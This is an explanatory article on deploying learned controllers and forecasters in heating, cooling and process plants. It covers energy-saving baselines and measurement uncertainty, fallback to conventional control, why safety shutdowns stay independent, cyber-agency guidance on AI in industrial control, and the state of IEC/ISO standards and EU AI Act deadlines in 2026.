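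The paper concludes that the evidence shows the controller's "fitness to take control", but not that it performs better than the old one. Even the weaker claim seems generous, because some recommendations still swing between extremes and the newer version's results are still unpublished.

The same system includes a forecaster that predicts each unit's next temperature and updates itself every five minutes. Its average error for the large air-handling units was 0.38 °C over 18 months of replayed data, without separate retraining. That error is low, but the developers measured it against the same thermometers the forecaster learns from, so a slow drift in one of them would hardly change it. Such a drift would probably also get past all five of the system's safeguards against corrupt readings.

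### A baseline the controller cannot influence

To measure savings, the hotel system's developers estimate how much energy the old controls would have used on the same day:

S = Ê − E.

E is the metered energy, Ê is the baseline's prediction of energy use under the old controls, and S is the saving. The baseline is fit only on days when the old controls ran the building, and it uses no output from the learned controller or the forecaster. It relies mostly on the weather, which the controller can't change.

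Including the learned controller's days in the baseline understates its savings. If a building uses 1,000 kWh on a typical day under the old controls and 900 kWh under the learned controller, the saving is 10%. A baseline fitted on equal numbers of both kinds of day would predict 950 kWh, and the saving would look like about 5%.

The developers tested the baseline at a second hotel. Over 46 days under the old controls, its predicted total was within 0.07% of the metered total. This understates how far off it was on individual days, because those errors largely cancelled out. Its typical daily error in later test periods was between 8.6% and 13.1% of average use.

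The model also failed one of its own acceptance limits, with an average bias of 7.85% over a 43-day validation period against a limit of 5%. The developers attribute this to a change at the hotel, which used 26% more energy in December 2025 than a year earlier, relative to the peak heat content of the outdoor air. If a learned controller had taken over that month, engineers might have blamed it for the increase.

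Retraining the baseline on 607 days under the old controls reduced the error in the total from 6.05% to 1.38% on a common test period. This was possible only because the old controls kept running. Once a learned controller runs every day, the plant produces no new data for the baseline, and the next change in the building will distort the estimated savings. Going back to the old controls for one day a week would prevent this but would give up about a seventh of the savings.

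The developers plan a trial in which the learned and old controls alternate daily. To estimate how long it must last, they use a relation from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers:

U = t × 1.26 × CV × √((n/n′) × (1 + 2/n) / m) / F.

U is the uncertainty as a share of the saving, and F is the saving as a share of baseline energy. CV is the baseline's typical daily error, n is the number of days used to fit it, and m is the number of days under the new controls. Because neighbouring days resemble each other, the n days carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent days, n′. The factor t is about 1 for 68% confidence and 2 for 95%.

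With a CV of 8.6% and 365 fitting days, it takes about four weeks to measure a 10% saving with an uncertainty of 50%, meaning 68% confidence that the true saving is between 5% and 15%. A 5% saving takes about four months to measure with the same relative uncertainty. These estimates use the developers' figures, which are optimistic. Using the 13.1% error instead would increase the four weeks to about nine. Requiring 95% confidence, with the CV still at 8.6%, would increase them to about 15. If the controllers alternate daily, it also takes twice as long to collect the same number of days under the new one.

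There are no savings to report yet because the energy meter at the hotel where the learned controller runs is awaiting repair, the baseline was tested at the other hotel, and the controller has not moved any valves.

Alternating days also protects against meter error. If the meter started reading 5% low after engineers fitted the baseline, a comparison with that baseline would show a 5% saving that did not exist. When the controllers run on alternate days, a constant meter error affects both equally.

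### Returning to conventional control

The old controller has to be ready to take over from the learned program. If the learned program has the coolant valve at 56% and the old controller restarts from a stored value of 50%, the handover disturbs the stream. Engineers avoid this by having the idle controller follow the actual valve position and start from there. They also have to update its settings when the plant changes. A controller tuned for the previous valve could open the new one twice as far as it should.

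Some triggers for a handover should not depend on the learned program. For the exchanger, they could include three cycles of missing data, a difference of more than 1 °C between the outlet thermometer and a separate one, or an operator pressing a button. An operator should not have to prove that the program is wrong before switching it off. It can stay off until an engineer has found the cause.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Running the old controls regularly keeps those skills in use and provides baseline data. If the old controls run only in emergencies, the operators on shift may never have used them.

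### Why the safety shutdown stays separate

Fallback keeps the plant running under another controller. A safety shutdown stops the process or brings it to a safe state when a measurement reaches a dangerous value. In the process industry, the system that performs this shutdown is called a safety instrumented system. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes a separate series of standards for these systems, IEC 61511 (IEC, 2026).

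The arithmetic shows why the shutdown needs its own sensor, logic and valve. Suppose the exchanger's control fails dangerously once every 10 years, and the shutdown fails to work one time in 100. If these failures are independent, an accident happens with a frequency of

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year,

or once in 1,000 years. Now suppose control and shutdown share a thermometer, and a false reading from it causes a tenth of the dangerous control failures. In those cases the shutdown doesn't act, so the frequency becomes

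0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109 a year,

or about once in 92 years. Sharing one thermometer makes the accident about 11 times as frequent.

A learned controller can also weaken the protection without sharing any equipment with it. If the controller runs the stream so close to the limit that the shutdown has to act once a year instead of once in 10 years, accidents become 10 times as frequent, even though the shutdown is as reliable as before. Engineers should therefore recheck their assumptions about the shutdown whenever an optimiser is given a wider range.

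The model can safely receive a copy of the shutdown's temperature reading for comparison, as long as it can't write anything back and doesn't use the reading for control. Maintenance models also shouldn't decide when to test the shutdown. A healthy-looking history doesn't justify skipping a test, because a shutdown can be broken for years without any symptom, as with the second high-level alarm at Texas City, which never sounded.

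ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers the use of non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. It also covers the use of AI within a safety function. This is much harder to justify for the models discussed here, because a test would need hundreds of equipment failures to show that a model misses fewer than 1% of them.

### What the cyber agencies advise

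On 3 December 2025, the US National Security Agency announced joint guidance on AI in industrial control (NSA, 2025). CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote the voluntary guidance with seven other agencies.

In one fictional assessment, a maintenance model for an industrial generator should detect possible failures 30 days ahead. The owners want 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. They also require that false alarms be rare, that alerts give operators enough context to act, and that data collection use no more than 80% of network bandwidth.

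The example leaves out missed failures, which is a serious gap if a real plant copies it. The only risk it lists is that a wrong prediction could lead the plant to replace equipment too early. A missed failure would usually cost more, but the example sets no limit on how many the model may miss. A plant could also meet the example's downtime and cost targets for a year by postponing repairs. Anyone who borrows the example should add a target for missed failures and a count of overdue work.

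CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing a model first on equipment built for tests, where simple simulations allow quick changes. More realistic tests outside production come next, including some with hardware in the loop. The agencies recommend moving the model into production for further tests only after enough of this testing, but they don't define how much is enough.

They also tell owners to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for instance when the model's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. They give no values, which is reasonable for guidance that covers both dams and factories, so each plant must choose its own. Owners should also make sure they can disable AI features in products they buy, and ask vendors to disclose any sign that a model can give improper advice.

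When a model only gives advice, the plant can review that advice through its existing process for approving changes. When a model can act, the agencies want owners to limit what it controls without a person involved, because problems can escalate before an operator notices them. Safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors can determine when a person has to step in. Human intervention helps only if the person has time to respond and information beyond the model's inputs, since an operator who approves a setpoint by looking at the same drifted thermometer adds little protection.

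Their firmest position is that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because these models can produce plausible but false information. Plants can still use them for other work. *From Data to Valves* describes plans for one that would review logs, write reports and help with commissioning but never command a valve.

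The agencies admit that international AI standards are mostly written for office and business computing, not industrial control. They also admit that AI decisions can be hard to trace in an audit, and that AI systems may not meet the safety certification that critical plants require. They consider it an open question whether methods for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use.

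### Standards in late 2026

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as the exchanger's shutdown. Its second edition dates from 2010. Voting on part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still listed that part as in development in mid-November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the new edition's expected date.

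The new edition addresses AI only briefly. According to IEC's summary, part 1 clarifies how AI fits into the scope, but the related requirements are limited to hazard and risk analysis, with references to guidance elsewhere. The draft's scope sorts AI software into classes. Roughly, existing safety methods are enough for class I, class II needs additional ones, and no adequate methods are known for class III. According to the British standards body BSI's page on the draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the standard applies to class I, and to class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the standard covers the hardware that runs the software but not the software itself.

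TS 22440, which BSI describes as a series on functional safety and AI, is meant to build on the 2024 ISO/IEC report. Like the report, it covers the use of conventional safety functions to protect a system that uses AI. According to ISO/IEC, the part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Engineers who want to put a neural network inside a safety function therefore have little settled guidance, and a conventional shutdown around the network is still easier to justify.

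Standards for maintenance predictions are much less demanding. ISO 13381-1, *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems — Prognostics* (2025), covers forecasts of machine faults. Its third edition's clause on AI and machine learning takes up less than a page. According to its introduction, the standard offers guidelines and concepts rather than strict procedures because forecasting can't be exact. It does list post-mortems as the last of five phases of condition monitoring, after detection, diagnosis, prognosis and recommendations. A plant that skips post-mortems won't find out which of the model's forecasts were right.

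### European law

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including certain safety components in regulated products and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, 2026), but a law of July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*.

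The same law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrows what counts as a safety component. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, tie the term to systems intended by their provider to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for performance optimisation or automation do not qualify. A program sold to save energy on the heat exchanger would therefore probably fall outside the definition, even if it ran the stream up to the safe limit. Because the classification depends on what the provider intends the program to do, a plant owner can't infer from it that a mistake by the program would be harmless.

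The law moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to another part of the AI Act's annex. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems therefore no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Until then, manufacturers may use harmonised standards adopted under the AI Act to show that they comply. Those standards are also late, which lawmakers gave as one reason for the delay.
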